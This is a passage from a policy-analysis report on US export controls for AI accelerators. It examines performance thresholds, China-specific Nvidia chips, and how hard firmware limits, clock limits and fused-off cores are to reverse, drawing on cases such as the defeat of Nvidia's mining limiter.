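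### Searching for the best legal chip

Nvidia's products show only what one company did with the dies it had. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) uses simulation to estimate how good a chip could be if it were designed for the thresholds from the beginning.

Ning and Wentzlaff used design space exploration, a systematic search through possible chip designs. They first identified the features that the rules limit, which are TPP, the bandwidth between devices and performance density. Architects can still vary much of the rest, such as memory bandwidth and the amount of fast memory on the die. Ning and Wentzlaff then searched among the designs that comply and estimated how fast each would run a large language model. Simulators for this purpose generally take a description of the hardware and a list of the model's computations, then estimate the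 running time and silicon area, so a researcher can compare many chips that nobody has built.

The best compliant designs beat a simulated restricted chip by 4% in prefill and by 27% in decode. This fits the arithmetic above. Prefill depends on the computing power that BIS limits, so better design gains little there, whereas designers can speed up decode by improving memory.

How much this result means depends on which restricted chip was the baseline. No chip that met the 2023 limits could plausibly beat an H100 at prefill, because it would have at most 30% of the H100's arithmetic performance, and in practice 15%. Either the baseline must have been much closer to the thresholds, or the winning designs met only the looser 2022 limits. The result does show that a legal chip can be faster on some jobs than a fairly similar chip that needs a licence, and a classification engineer should expect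 to see such cases. It does not show that a legal chip can equal the best chip on the market.

A later simulation by Ning, Wentzlaff and two others supports the same conclusion, although its purpose was to cut costs and was unrelated to export rules. The team designed separate chips for prefill and decode. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the decode chips reached 97% of the decode performance of a simulated H100 with a power rating 28% lower. The prefill chips were 8% faster than the H100 at prefill and cost 52% less. If data centres adopt specialised chips like these, chipmakers will have good commercial reasons to put less arithmetic capacity in the decode chips, and some may fall below a TPP threshold unintentionally.

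Ning and Wentzlaff mainly propose adding limits on architecture to the limits on performance. If BIS knows only a chip's theoretical arithmetic performance (TPP), the chip's real speed on a language model could lie anywhere in a wide range. Combining TPP with architectural limits made that range up to 42.4 times narrower, the best case among those they tried. For example, if chips with the same TPP generated anywhere from 15 to 100 tokens per second, a 42-fold reduction would leave a spread of about 2 tokens per second.

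They would also replace the marketing-based distinction between data-centre chips and others with one based on architecture. They propose a class of gaming chips whose design limits their AI performance, possibly by restricting memory bandwidth. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300 and so needs a licence for export to China. The H20, with less than half that score but four times the memory bandwidth, did not need one until April 2025. The H20 is the better chip for running large language models, and a rule that took memory into account would have ranked it above the RTX 4090.

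Ning and Wentzlaff's simulation does not show whether a foundry could make the chip with an acceptable number of defects, or how long the software would take to catch up. Lagging software has caused many AI chips that looked good on paper to fail. They simulated inference, so their percentages do not carry over to training, where thousands of chips have to work in step. The results also apply only to the kinds of model they chose. If a new architecture read less of its memory for each token, arithmetic speed would matter more again, and a limit tuned to today's models would start to misclassify chips again.

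### Do thresholds only steer design?

Critics argue that BIS's thresholds in effect give chipmakers a design specification, which they meet within a year or so. *Whack-a-Chip* calls limiting chips by performance thresholds "deeply flawed", because developers can sidestep a measure like TPP with more efficient training software. It cites a large model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, counts more than a million accelerators that were made specially for China to skirt the line and shipped legally, including the H20, AMD's MI308X and two versions of Intel's Gaudi chip.

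The software argument is the weaker of the two. More efficient training reduces the hardware needed for a given model, so it may weaken the controls in absolute terms. But American companies can also train more efficiently, and they have far more computing power, so the disadvantage of having slower chips remains.

The million chips are a better objection. If all of them had been H20s, they would have had the arithmetic of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. Whether that counts as failure depends on the aim of the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing, by cutting off access to high-end chips, as the first goal of the 2022 controls. Losing 85% of the arithmetic per chip does impair training, though at that scale it would have done little to impair the use of trained models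 to answer questions.

The controls also steered Nvidia's designs, because each revision closed the workaround it had used before and left it with a less attractive one. The H800 kept all of its arithmetic performance, the H20 lost 85% of it, and the 6000D, designed after the limit was extended to memory, was a chip that the big buyers didn't much want. A numerical limit that officials are willing to revise should work roughly this way, and in 2023 the Bureau said it would keep reviewing control parameters that might need re-evaluation over time. SemiAnalysis also argues that the controls are effective but need continued updates and stronger enforcement, though it was writing mainly about chipmaking equipment.

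*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. A fixed ceiling therefore falls further behind the best chip every year without any action by BIS. In 2023 the H100 had 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. By the end of 2025, the paper calculates, the gap between the best controlled chip and the best uncontrolled one had reached 23.6 times. It calculates that the change of policy on the H200 cut this gap to 3.54 times, a 6.7-fold reduction. That one licensing decision narrowed the gap by a larger factor than two years of chip progress had widened it.

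Those gaps are in arithmetic, but memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over three years, at these rates, arithmetic grows about 4.3 times and memory bandwidth about 1.9 times, so a typical chip ends up with more than twice as much arithmetic for each byte its memory can deliver. A maker can then remove more of the arithmetic before memory-bound programs slow down. The better reason to update TPP limits is that they measure arithmetic, the resource chips are least short of.

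Updating the rules also has drawbacks. When a commenter asked for longer notice of the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers substantial time to stockpile. Any change announced in advance carries some of that risk. Changes without notice, such as the April 2025 letter, avoid the rush but leave companies holding billions of dollars of stock designed in good faith for the old rule. A letter to one company also doesn't inform the others. A classification engineer at a smaller firm who read 3A090 that summer would have found no limit on a finished processor's memory bandwidth, and would have had to learn of it from Nvidia's filings and the press.

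BIS could avoid some of these redesigns if, before publishing a threshold, it had its own engineers, or researchers like Ning and Wentzlaff, search for the best chip that would pass. It could then ask whether it would accept the export of a million such chips. This would not have taken a simulator in 2022, because the rule covered only chips that met two conditions, and slowing an H100's chip-to-chip links was an obvious way to avoid one of them.

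## Checking whether a lowered clock or firmware limit can be undone

A chip sold below a threshold stays below it only if its limits hold after the sale. If the maker got under the threshold by lowering the clock, every arithmetic unit still works, and the buyer only has to run them faster to exceed it. Anyone judging such a chip has to estimate how much faster it could run, then find out what prevents the owner from raising the clock.

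### What holds a clock down

A chip's slowest circuit limits its clock speed. In each clock cycle, signals have to pass through a chain of transistors and settle before the next cycle begins. If the clock runs too fast, some results come out wrong. A higher voltage makes the transistors switch faster, which allows a higher clock speed, but it also increases power use, and too much voltage wears transistors out early or destroys them.

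Written as a formula, the switching power described earlier is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage, C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits and a is the share of them that switch on a typical tick. When voltage rises in step with frequency, the same cube rule that makes slowing a chip attractive makes speeding it up expensive. Running 10% faster takes 33% more power, 20% faster takes 73% more, and 50% faster takes 3.4 times as much. A 400-watt chip would need about 690 watts for the 20% gain, and the board's power supply and the cooler would have to cope with it. Near the top of the range even this is optimistic, because voltage has to rise faster than frequency, and eventually more voltage adds no speed at all.

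Firmware adjusts a modern chip's clock speed many times a second. It holds a table of clock speeds with the voltage each one needs, along with limits on power, temperature and voltage, and it picks the fastest speed that stays within all the limits. A maker who wants a slower product can remove the fastest speeds from the table or lower one of the limits. If a chip already draws all the power it is allowed, raising only its clock limit won't make it faster.

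The speed an owner could recover therefore depends on how far the maker rated the chip below its natural speed. The easiest way to estimate this is to look for another product that uses the same die. If the maker sells that die at 2 gigahertz with ordinary cooling, a version rated at 1 gigahertz could probably run twice as fast, while one rated at 1.9 gigahertz could gain little.

By this test, an A100 slowed to 0.67 gigahertz, just slow enough to escape both tiers of ECCN 3A090, would have been alarming. Its design speed is 1.41 gigahertz, so an owner who lifted the limit would have got 2.1 times the rated performance. Nvidia never sold such a chip. For the H20, it instead switched off most of the arithmetic units, so raising the clock would restore much less of the lost performance.

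The H20 would reach its threshold with a 1.4% higher clock speed, but to match an H100 through clock speed alone it would have to run at 6.7 times its current speed. It starts at around 2 gigahertz, so it would need more than 13 gigahertz, which no processor approaches, and by the cube rule about 300 times the power. If an owner raised the clock speed by 20%, which is a generous assumption, the chip would score about 2,840, or 18% of an H100's score. On the invented 70-billion-parameter model of the previous section, it would process a 2,000-token prompt in 0.79 seconds instead of 0.95, and would cut the 17.5 milliseconds it takes to generate each token by less than 0.1 milliseconds.

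So a slight increase in clock speed can put a chip over a legal threshold while giving its owner almost no extra performance. An official who treats every crossing as a serious breach will spend a lot of effort on the 1.4% that separates the H20 from the threshold. The possible performance gain is a better guide to the risk than the chip's distance from the threshold.

### The RTX 4090 D and the RTX 5090 D

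Nvidia's gaming cards for China are also just below the limit that applies to them, and the clock speed matters more in their case. The ordinary RTX 4090 has 16,384 small processors, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, and a boost clock of 2.52 gigahertz. For each core, its AI circuits can do four 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. That gives 16,384 × 4 × 2.52 billion, or about 165 trillion a second, and a TPP of 2 × 165 × 16, or about 5,285. This is 10% over the limit of 4,800, which agrees with Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*.

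In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which has the same boost clock as the RTX 4090 but 14,592 cores instead of 16,384. Its TPP is about 4,707, or 2% below the export control threshold. TechNode's *Nvidia launches Chinese version of RTX 4090 to bypass US regulations* (2023) and Jon Peddie Research both reported a 12.8% cut in cores, but these core counts give a cut of 10.9%.

Nvidia could have kept every core and lowered the clock by a little over 9%, to about 2.28 gigahertz. An owner would then have had to raise the clock by only 10% to restore the RTX 4090's performance. Because the 4090 D has fewer cores, it has to run at 2.83 gigahertz to match the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed. By the cube rule, that would take roughly 600 watts, and the card is rated for 425. The design Nvidia chose is much harder to undo, although both would have had almost the same score.

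The legal line is much closer than that. A 4090 D reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 2.57 gigahertz, 2% above its rated clock. Gaming cards often run faster than their rated boost clock when they are cool and have power to spare, and reviewers generally recorded the ordinary RTX 4090 at about 2.7 gigahertz in games. At that speed, an unmodified 4090 D would have a TPP of about 5,040. Games are a poor test, though, because they leave much of the AI circuitry idle. Heavy matrix arithmetic draws more power, so a card with a firm 425-watt limit would probably run it at a lower clock.

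None of this changes the card's classification, which depends on the highest speed the maker claims. But that rule may explain some of the limits Nvidia put on the card. Companies such as MSI build their own versions of Nvidia's cards and often sell them with a faster clock. A 4090 D advertised at 2.6 gigahertz would score 4,856 and need a licence or an exception. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reported that Nvidia had restricted overclocking even on its partners' cards, and TweakTown relayed reports that there would be no factory-overclocked models.

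TechPowerUp reported limits in the card's firmware, in its driver and in the number of enabled cores. The card also has its own device ID, which prevents owners from loading the RTX 4090's firmware onto it. According to TweakTown, it is about 5% slower than the RTX 4090, and Nvidia said it had worked extensively with the US government while developing the card. Officials therefore probably knew how thin the margin was and accepted it.

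3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the RTX 5090 D has virtually the same specifications as the RTX 5090, including both clock speeds, but that Nvidia advertises 29% lower AI performance for it, 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352. These figures count 4-bit operations with sparsity. Halving them to remove the sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the 5090 D, which is 1% under the export-control threshold.

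| Chip | TPP | Speed-up needed to reach the threshold | Speed-up needed to match the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1.4% | 568% (H100) |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 2.0% | 12% (RTX 4090) |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1.1% | 41% (RTX 5090) |

The three chips look alike in the third column but quite different in the fourth. The 5090 D is the hardest to judge. Its general-purpose cores and clock are unchanged, so the missing 29% comes from some limit on the AI circuits alone, and the published specifications do not show whether the silicon, the firmware or the driver enforces it. If the silicon does, the 41% gain from removing the limit is permanently out of reach. If the firmware does, the chip may still be able to do all of the RTX 5090's arithmetic, and the export limit is only as strong as Nvidia's firmware security.

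### Who can change a firmware limit

An owner can change a driver setting, but signed firmware is much harder to change. The maker signs firmware by running it through a calculation that uses a secret key to produce a signature. The device checks that signature with a matching public key, usually fixed in the silicon, and won't run the firmware if even one digit of the code has changed.

A valid signature proves that the code came from whoever holds the key and has not been altered since. The code may still have bugs, be out of date, or be something the maker never meant to release. If the signed code reads a speed limit from an unprotected location, the signature does not protect that limit.

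*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the best public account of how this works on a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. It analyses the H100's "confidential computing" mode, which lets a customer use a rented chip without exposing data to the company that owns the machine. A small security processor on the chip starts first and checks itself. The driver then passes it the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip, and the security processor lets that firmware run only after checking Nvidia's signatures. During manufacture, Nvidia also burns a unique identity key into fuses, and the chip uses keys derived from such identities to sign reports about its own state.

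The system is meant to resist an attacker much like an owner who wants to evade an export limit: someone who controls the host computer, can load firmware onto the card and can remove the card from its slot. Gu and colleagues leave out attackers who open the package and probe the wiring inside, and describe such attacks as technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip permanently. That would be a serious obstacle for a buyer with thousands of chips to restore, though a laboratory that only wanted to learn a chip's secrets could accept ruining a few.

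Nvidia built confidential computing to keep data private rather than to limit speed, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could raise a clock. They also had to infer much of the design by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip, because Nvidia's public documents leave many details undefined and most of the firmware is closed. An official who wants to know where the H20 stores its clock limit, and whether a signature covers it, will have to ask Nvidia.

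Signed limits can fail in several ways. The maker can release unrestricted software by mistake, or a thief can steal and publish it. An outsider can exploit a bug in the signed code. Users can find a way to do the restricted job that the limiter does not recognise. Someone with physical access to the chip can tamper with the hardware. Three of these threatened the industry's best-documented recent speed limit, which was unrelated to export controls.

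### How Nvidia's mining limiter failed

In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded computers for doing large amounts of arithmetic. That February, Nvidia introduced Lite Hash Rate (LHR) on the RTX 3060, a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without slowing games. Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter by changing the driver, because the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another.

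The first version of Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than a month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that Nvidia accidentally published the wrong driver, which gave everyone full mining speed. Nvidia quickly withdrew it, but people had already downloaded copies. Nvidia had signed the driver itself, so nobody had to break any cryptography to remove the limit.

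Nvidia then revised the limiter and put it on almost the whole RTX 30 series. Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB* dates the first cards sold as Lite Hash Rate (LHR) to May 2021. By August, developers of mining software had restored mining to about 70% of full speed. PC Gamer credits the program NBMiner, while TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* credits the mining company NiceHash, which announced its own 70% version that month.

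The remaining 30% took another nine months. NiceHash announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, according to The Cryptonomist. The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed it on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 million hashes (mining calculations) per second, compared with 85–88 million using the earlier workaround. However, at least one RTX 3060 owner saw no improvement, according to PC Gamer.

Two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter and were not affected. Within weeks NiceHash had unlocked them to 90%, up from a cap that Digital Trends' *The last Nvidia GPUs have been cracked by crypto miners* gives as 50%. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash now considered every RTX 30 card either fully or 90% unlocked.

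| Version of the limiter | First sold | What happened | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (RTX 3060) | February 2021 | Nvidia published an unrestricted driver by mistake | Under a month |
| Second (most RTX 30 cards) | May 2021 | 70% of full speed by August 2021, 100% in May 2022 | About 3 months in part, 12 in full |
| Third (RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12 GB) | January 2022 | 90% of full speed soon after the full unlock of the second | About 4 months |

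Tom's Hardware and Digital Trends both report that the unlock for the third version required a recent official Nvidia driver, so the miners' cards were still running Nvidia's own signed driver. The limiter failed even though, as far as anyone has shown, the signatures worked as designed.

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter from its cards. Nvidia did not do so, but the group published two old Nvidia certificates, and malware writers soon used them to make their drivers look genuine to Windows. Windows uses those certificates to check drivers, but the chips don't use them to check firmware, so the theft did not give anyone control of the cards. It does show that a company's signing material can leak. A leaked firmware key would be far worse, because a maker can't easily replace a public key fixed in millions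 of chips.

This history may overstate the risk that an export limit will be undone. Nvidia had the unusually hard task of slowing Ethereum mining while leaving every other job at full speed, so the chip kept all its capability and the limiter had to detect mining. A ceiling on the clock applies to every job, which leaves less to exploit. The miners also had a large, legal market, with millions of cards, owners who earned more from every extra hash, and developers who took a fee. The contest ended when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

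In other respects an export limit is harder to protect. A Chinese laboratory with 10,000 restricted chips has much more at stake than a miner with six graphics cards, and it can hire better engineers. Either kind of limit is difficult to repair once broken. Nvidia could put an improved limiter into new cards, but owners of old ones had no reason to install an update that slowed their hardware. Of the chips discussed here, the RTX 5090 D is most like an LHR card, because Nvidia has limited one kind of work and left the rest at full speed.

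### Firmware security since 2022

Nvidia's data-centre chips are better defended than the gaming cards of 2021. The H100, for example, checks its firmware when it starts up. But firmware signing is not universal, even on new hardware. *FAARM* (2025) examines Arm's Mali graphics processors, which are mostly used in phones and other small devices. A small controller on the processor runs its own firmware, and an attacker who has already taken over the device's privileged software can replace that firmware without any signature check.

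*FAARM* proposes a fix in which the most privileged software on the main processor verifies the controller's firmware before any protected work starts. The design requires the vendor's signature, locks the firmware in memory after the check and refuses older versions (anti-rollback). Mali processors are far too weak to come near 3A090, so the flaw itself is not an export problem. But it shows that a designer may leave out firmware verification, so an official should not assume that an unfamiliar company's "firmware-limited" AI chip checks who wrote its firmware.

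Systems that use signed firmware can still have bugs. In November 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council relayed Nvidia's warnings about flaws in the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. The most serious flaw let privileged users reach protected areas of the main chip, and another let them tamper with hardware resources. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-47626* records another flaw, from 2026, in the machine's system firmware that could let a privileged attacker run their own code. It is rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity, and Nvidia has fixed it in newer versions.

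These advisories do not show that anyone can raise the speed of the DGX Spark, which is a small machine related to the data-centre products. Security analysts score a flaw as less severe when an attacker must already have local access and high privileges, as the 2026 flaw requires, because an outsider would have to break in first. An owner who wants to lift an export limit has both from the day of delivery. The scores therefore understate the flaws that matter most here, and a classification engineer should ignore the reduction for required access and privileges.

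Security patches are also less effective when a chip's owner benefits from the flaw, because the owner can decline to install them. Anti-rollback won't help, since it only stops a device from returning to older firmware after an update. The maker can fix units it has not yet shipped, but it can fix the others only if it has some way to make them stop working without the update, which few buyers would accept.

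An inspector also can't rely on a suspect chip's own counters. The H100 has counters for its operations, instructions, link traffic and power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were built for debugging, not to resist tampering. Timing a known job is more convincing. Multiplying two matrices of 50,000 by 50,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes about 250 trillion operations, so an H20 at its rated 148 trillion operations a second needs at least 1.7 seconds. If one finishes in 1.2 seconds, it is working at more than 200 trillion operations a second, whatever its counters show. A slow result proves less, because an owner could restore the limit before the inspector arrives.

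### Interconnect caps and the word "programmable"

Firmware can limit a chip's link speed as well as its clock, and for link speed the 2022 rule did cover limits that someone could undo. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied its link test to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate.

The phrase covered only the links, not the arithmetic. A technical note also required exporters to assume the highest link speed the manufacturer claims, so they apparently started from that figure and then had to consider whether any setting could make the links faster.

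The entry did not define "programmable". On a strict reading, which counts reprogramming by the maker, only a limit in the silicon would pass, because a maker with the signing key can reprogram almost any chip whose limit sits in firmware. On a looser reading, which counts only reprogramming by the customer, any properly signed firmware limit would also pass. BIS would have had good reason to prefer the strict reading in 2022, since it was trying to stop chips from gaining speed after export, but the text supports either.

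If accurate, Nvidia's assurance that nobody could program the A800 past the limit satisfied both readings. Nvidia gave AI Business a more specific version, reported in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that attributed the limit to the hardware. Neither statement came with evidence an outsider could check. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and that the department declined to comment.

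The A800 was almost certainly the same silicon as the A100. Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight told Lee that it looked like a repackaged A100, and one of the Chinese servers offered with the A800 had earlier appeared in promotional material with the A100. If so, the die had circuits for all twelve links, with four of them disabled. Whether a buyer could re-enable such circuits depends more on fuses than on firmware.

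The 2023 rewrite dropped the word along with the link test, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation is confusing. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, the Bureau replied that it was retaining the parameter in the revised 3A090, but the revised 3A090 contains no such parameter. The Bureau may have meant 3A991.p, an entry for less sensitive chips, which still includes a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second.

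Removing the phrase made sense for the links, because BIS no longer limited them. But it was the entry's only wording about whether a limit would last, and BIS removed it just as makers were moving to designs that depend on reduced computing power. BIS could restore the phrase and apply it to TPP. The RTX 5090 D would then need a licence or an exception if anyone could program its AI circuits back to full speed.

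A revived clause would need more careful drafting than the 2022 original. It would have to name the people who must be unable to lift the limit and, unlike the original, allow for the limit being broken later. It took a year for anyone to fully unlock the second version of Nvidia's mining limiter, and nobody could have known the date in advance. If a similar flaw appeared in an export-limited chip, BIS could not recover the units already in China, but it could require a licence for the next shipment. A maker would reasonably want to know beforehand how much restored speed would trigger that requirement. A threshold on the gain, say 10% of TPP, would settle this and avoid disputes over small gains, such as an H20 that runs 2% fast.

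### Has anyone restored a China-model chip?

There appears to be no public case of anyone using firmware to restore a data-centre chip that Nvidia or AMD had cut down for China. This is some evidence that the limits are hard to undo, because Chinese companies bought more than a million such accelerators and employ some of the best engineers in the world. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and has described in detail how it designed the model and its software around the chips' slower links. It would have had little reason to do this if it could have switched the missing links back on.

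The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a successful unlock of a data-centre chip is less likely to become public than one of a gaming card. NiceHash advertised its success because every new user earned it money. A laboratory that restored an H800 would tell nobody, since publicity would invite an investigation of its suppliers and a patch in the next batch. Hobbyists, who find and publish many of the flaws in gaming cards, rarely own data-centre processors. Nvidia may also learn of failures from its customers and fix them without announcing it.

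The lack of reported unlocks is also weak evidence about chips with a different kind of limit. The H800's links and the H20's arithmetic may be hard to restore because Nvidia disabled them in silicon. If so, their record doesn't show that a future chip limited by a clock table would be hard to unlock. Nor is it evidence about chips from smaller designers, who may not sign their firmware.

The lack of cases may also be because buyers had an easier option. In the years when a buyer might have tried to restore an H800 or an H20, intact H100s were on sale inside China, as the purchases CSIS described show. Breaking a lock takes skilled people, may ruin expensive hardware and might recover only part of the speed. A smuggled chip costs more but runs at full speed. As long as buyers have that choice, firmware limits on data-centre chips will not have been tested hard.

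## Checking whether a cut-down chip can be restored

Raising the H20's clock speed would recover little of its missing computing power, so an owner would have to get switched-off circuits working again to restore it. This is possible only if the circuits are free of defects and the owner can undo whatever keeps them off.

### Why makers sell dies with parts switched off

Chipmakers bin large dies because tiny flaws would otherwise make many of them unsaleable. Yield, the share of dies that work, is generally higher for smaller dies, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Designers of large chips repeat the same block of circuitry many times, so that a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold.

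In Nvidia's chips, this block is the streaming multiprocessor (SM). The H100's die, called GH100, has 144 SMs according to Nvidia's white paper, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 132 of them as active in the H100. Each SM contains 128 general-purpose cores and four tensor cores. The tensor cores do the matrix arithmetic of AI models and provide nearly all of the chip's TPP.

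Suppose a foundry leaves 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, scattered at random. (Foundries keep the real figures secret.) A GH100 die covers 8.14 square centimetres, so it has 0.81 flaws on average. The share of dies with no flaws is e^(−0.81), or 44%, which is about 27 dies on a wafer of 60. Now suppose SMs fill half the die, a flaw in an SM spoils only that SM, and a flaw anywhere else spoils the whole die. About 40 of the 60 dies have no flaw outside their SMs. Of these, 27 have no faulty SM, 11 have one and two have two. Nvidia could sell all 40 as H100s, 13 more than if it sold only flawless dies.

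In this example Nvidia switches off 12 SMs per die when, on average, only 0.4 are faulty, so about 97% of the disabled SMs work. The real share is probably lower, because flaws cluster and some SMs work but run slowly or use too much power. Still, Nvidia must have switched off mostly good SMs to make a chip as heavily cut as the H20, which appears to have 66 SMs off. Even with five times as many flaws, fewer than one in a million otherwise sound dies would have 13 faulty SMs, let alone 66.

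Turning disabled units back on restores performance only if they work, since a faulty unit gives wrong answers. Chipmakers were disabling working units to fill gaps in their price ranges long before export controls, as *Phenom II*, a 2009 Tom's Hardware article on an AMD processor, explains. An official can ask the maker for its test records, which should show how many of the disabled units passed.

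The table lists six Nvidia products made from three dies. The AD102 figures come from TechPowerUp. Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX card for cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

| Die | SMs on the die | Product | SMs active |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 | 144 | RTX 4090 | 128 |
| AD102 | 144 | RTX 4090 D | 114 |
| GH100 | 144 | H100 | 132 |
| GH100 | 144 | H20 | 78 (unconfirmed) |
| GA100 | 128 | A100 | 108 |
| GA100 | 128 | CMP 170HX | 70 |

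### How a maker switches units off

The maker usually disables units with fuses. These are hardest to bypass when a circuit applies their settings at start-up, before any software runs. Firmware can also disable units using its own list instead of fuses.

A third method uses the package's wiring. The packaging company connects certain contacts on the die to a fixed voltage or leaves them open, and the chip reads them to determine which product it is. The buyer would have to open the package to change the wiring. But the packaging company could wire the die as the faster product in the first place, so the maker has to trust that company. Fuses avoid this risk if the maker blows them before the dies leave for packaging.

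### When owners got their cores back

Owners of consumer chips restored disabled units fairly often in the 2000s. TechPowerUp's *Motherboard Vendors Confirm Phenom II X3 Core Unlock, Luck Needed* (2009) reports that owners could convert some of Nvidia's mid-2000s GeForce 6800 XT graphics cards into higher models with software alone. A TechPowerUp commenter remembered a near-perfect success rate with one brand of Radeon X1800 GTO card, but this is a single anecdote.

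The best-documented case is AMD's Phenom II X3, a processor with three working cores on a four-core die. In February 2009 the Korean website Playwares reported that a setting on some motherboards switched on the fourth core, which made a $135 processor roughly equivalent to a $190 one. Motherboard makers tried it and had partial success.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable success rate for unlocking disabled cores. Tom's Hardware tested two AMD chips from the same production week and design revision, and only one unlocked. That chip ran at 3.3 gigahertz for an hour with three cores, but soon failed at the same speed and voltage with the fourth core on. AMD may therefore have had a good reason to disable that core, even though it worked at lower speeds.

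TechPowerUp attributed the unlock to flaws in the BIOS, the firmware that starts up a computer. A motherboard's firmware could override whatever AMD had done to the fourth core. AMD then tried to block the unlock through the board makers, and Gigabyte told Tom's Hardware that boards using AMD's latest processor code would prevent it. AMD also removed the relevant function from its next chipset. Asus brought core unlocking back anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meet Zosma*, which describes how an owner could go from four cores to six on a later Phenom II.

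AMD was relying on board makers to keep the cores locked, but they were competing for customers who wanted free cores. Tom's Hardware put the cost to AMD at $55 for each unlocked X3. A fuse that the chip's own circuits enforce doesn't depend on board makers, which is a strong commercial reason to use one. A reader's comment on a Tom's Hardware article about the H20 asserts that Nvidia has disabled SMs with fuses for many years and that new firmware cannot restore them. The comment cites no evidence, but it is consistent with the lack of reports of owners regaining SMs on recent Nvidia cards.

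The CMP 170HX is a closer parallel to the H20 than any of these, because Nvidia made it from a data-centre die, switched off whole SMs and restricted the arithmetic in the rest. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) raised the card's 32-bit speed from 0.39 to about 6.2 trillion operations per second, half the theoretical maximum, by changing only the software that ran on it. Its 64-bit speed stayed at or below about a sixty-fourth of the theoretical maximum, and Xing knew of no remedy.

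For AI, the gains were modest. In a test with a small language model, the card read prompts at only 14–45% of the speed its SM count would suggest, which Xing thought was probably because the tensor cores were unusable. The general-purpose cores could in theory do about 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 800 compared with the A100's 4,992. In PyTorch, the standard AI software, they reached only 6.3 trillion. Xing got around a throttle on particular operations but restored none of the missing SMs or any other disabled hardware. However, one independent researcher's work on one card is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do.

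### Reversing a fuse in a laboratory

Laboratories that investigate chip failures can image individual circuits with microscopes and cut or add tiny wires with ion beams. In principle, they could bypass a fuse or alter the circuit that reads it. There appears to be no public report of anyone doing this to a modern AI processor, or of what it would cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that one machine can alter one H20 per day and half the chips survive. To get 2,048 working chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, a buyer would need 4,096 H20s and more than 11 years of machine time. An H20 cost around $12,000, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so each restored chip would cost about $24,000 before machines and staff. That is close to the commonly quoted price of an H100, so smuggling would remain easier.

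A flaw in how the chip enforces its fuse settings would be much more serious, because it could affect every chip of that model and cost almost nothing per unit to exploit, as the Phenom II's did. Makers often build in a way to override fuse settings during testing, which they have to lock before the chip ships. An official should therefore ask which circuit enforces the fuse settings and whether any firmware or test mode, including the maker's own, can override it.

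### How Nvidia cut down the H20

Tom's Hardware confirms that Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's GH100 die, and IFP, a Washington think tank, identifies the same die in the H200. So a teardown would probably show all 144 SMs in place.

Mujtaba reports that Nvidia never disclosed how many of the H20's SMs work, but the data sheet contains a clue. The H20 can do 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its general-purpose cores, 66% of the H100's 67 trillion. For 16-bit operations, which run on the tensor cores, it has 15% of the H100's speed. Disabling whole SMs would cut both speeds by the same proportion, so Nvidia must have restricted the tensor cores separately.

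The figure of 78 SMs comes from a published result for an H20 on Geekbench 6, a general performance test. That would be 59% of the H100's count. At the H100's top clock speed of 1.98 gigahertz, 78 SMs would perform about 39 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but the data sheet lists 44 trillion, which would take about 87 SMs. Either the H20 has a faster clock or the count is wrong. Software like this repeats what the driver reports, and an examiner cannot use it to find out why the other SMs are off.

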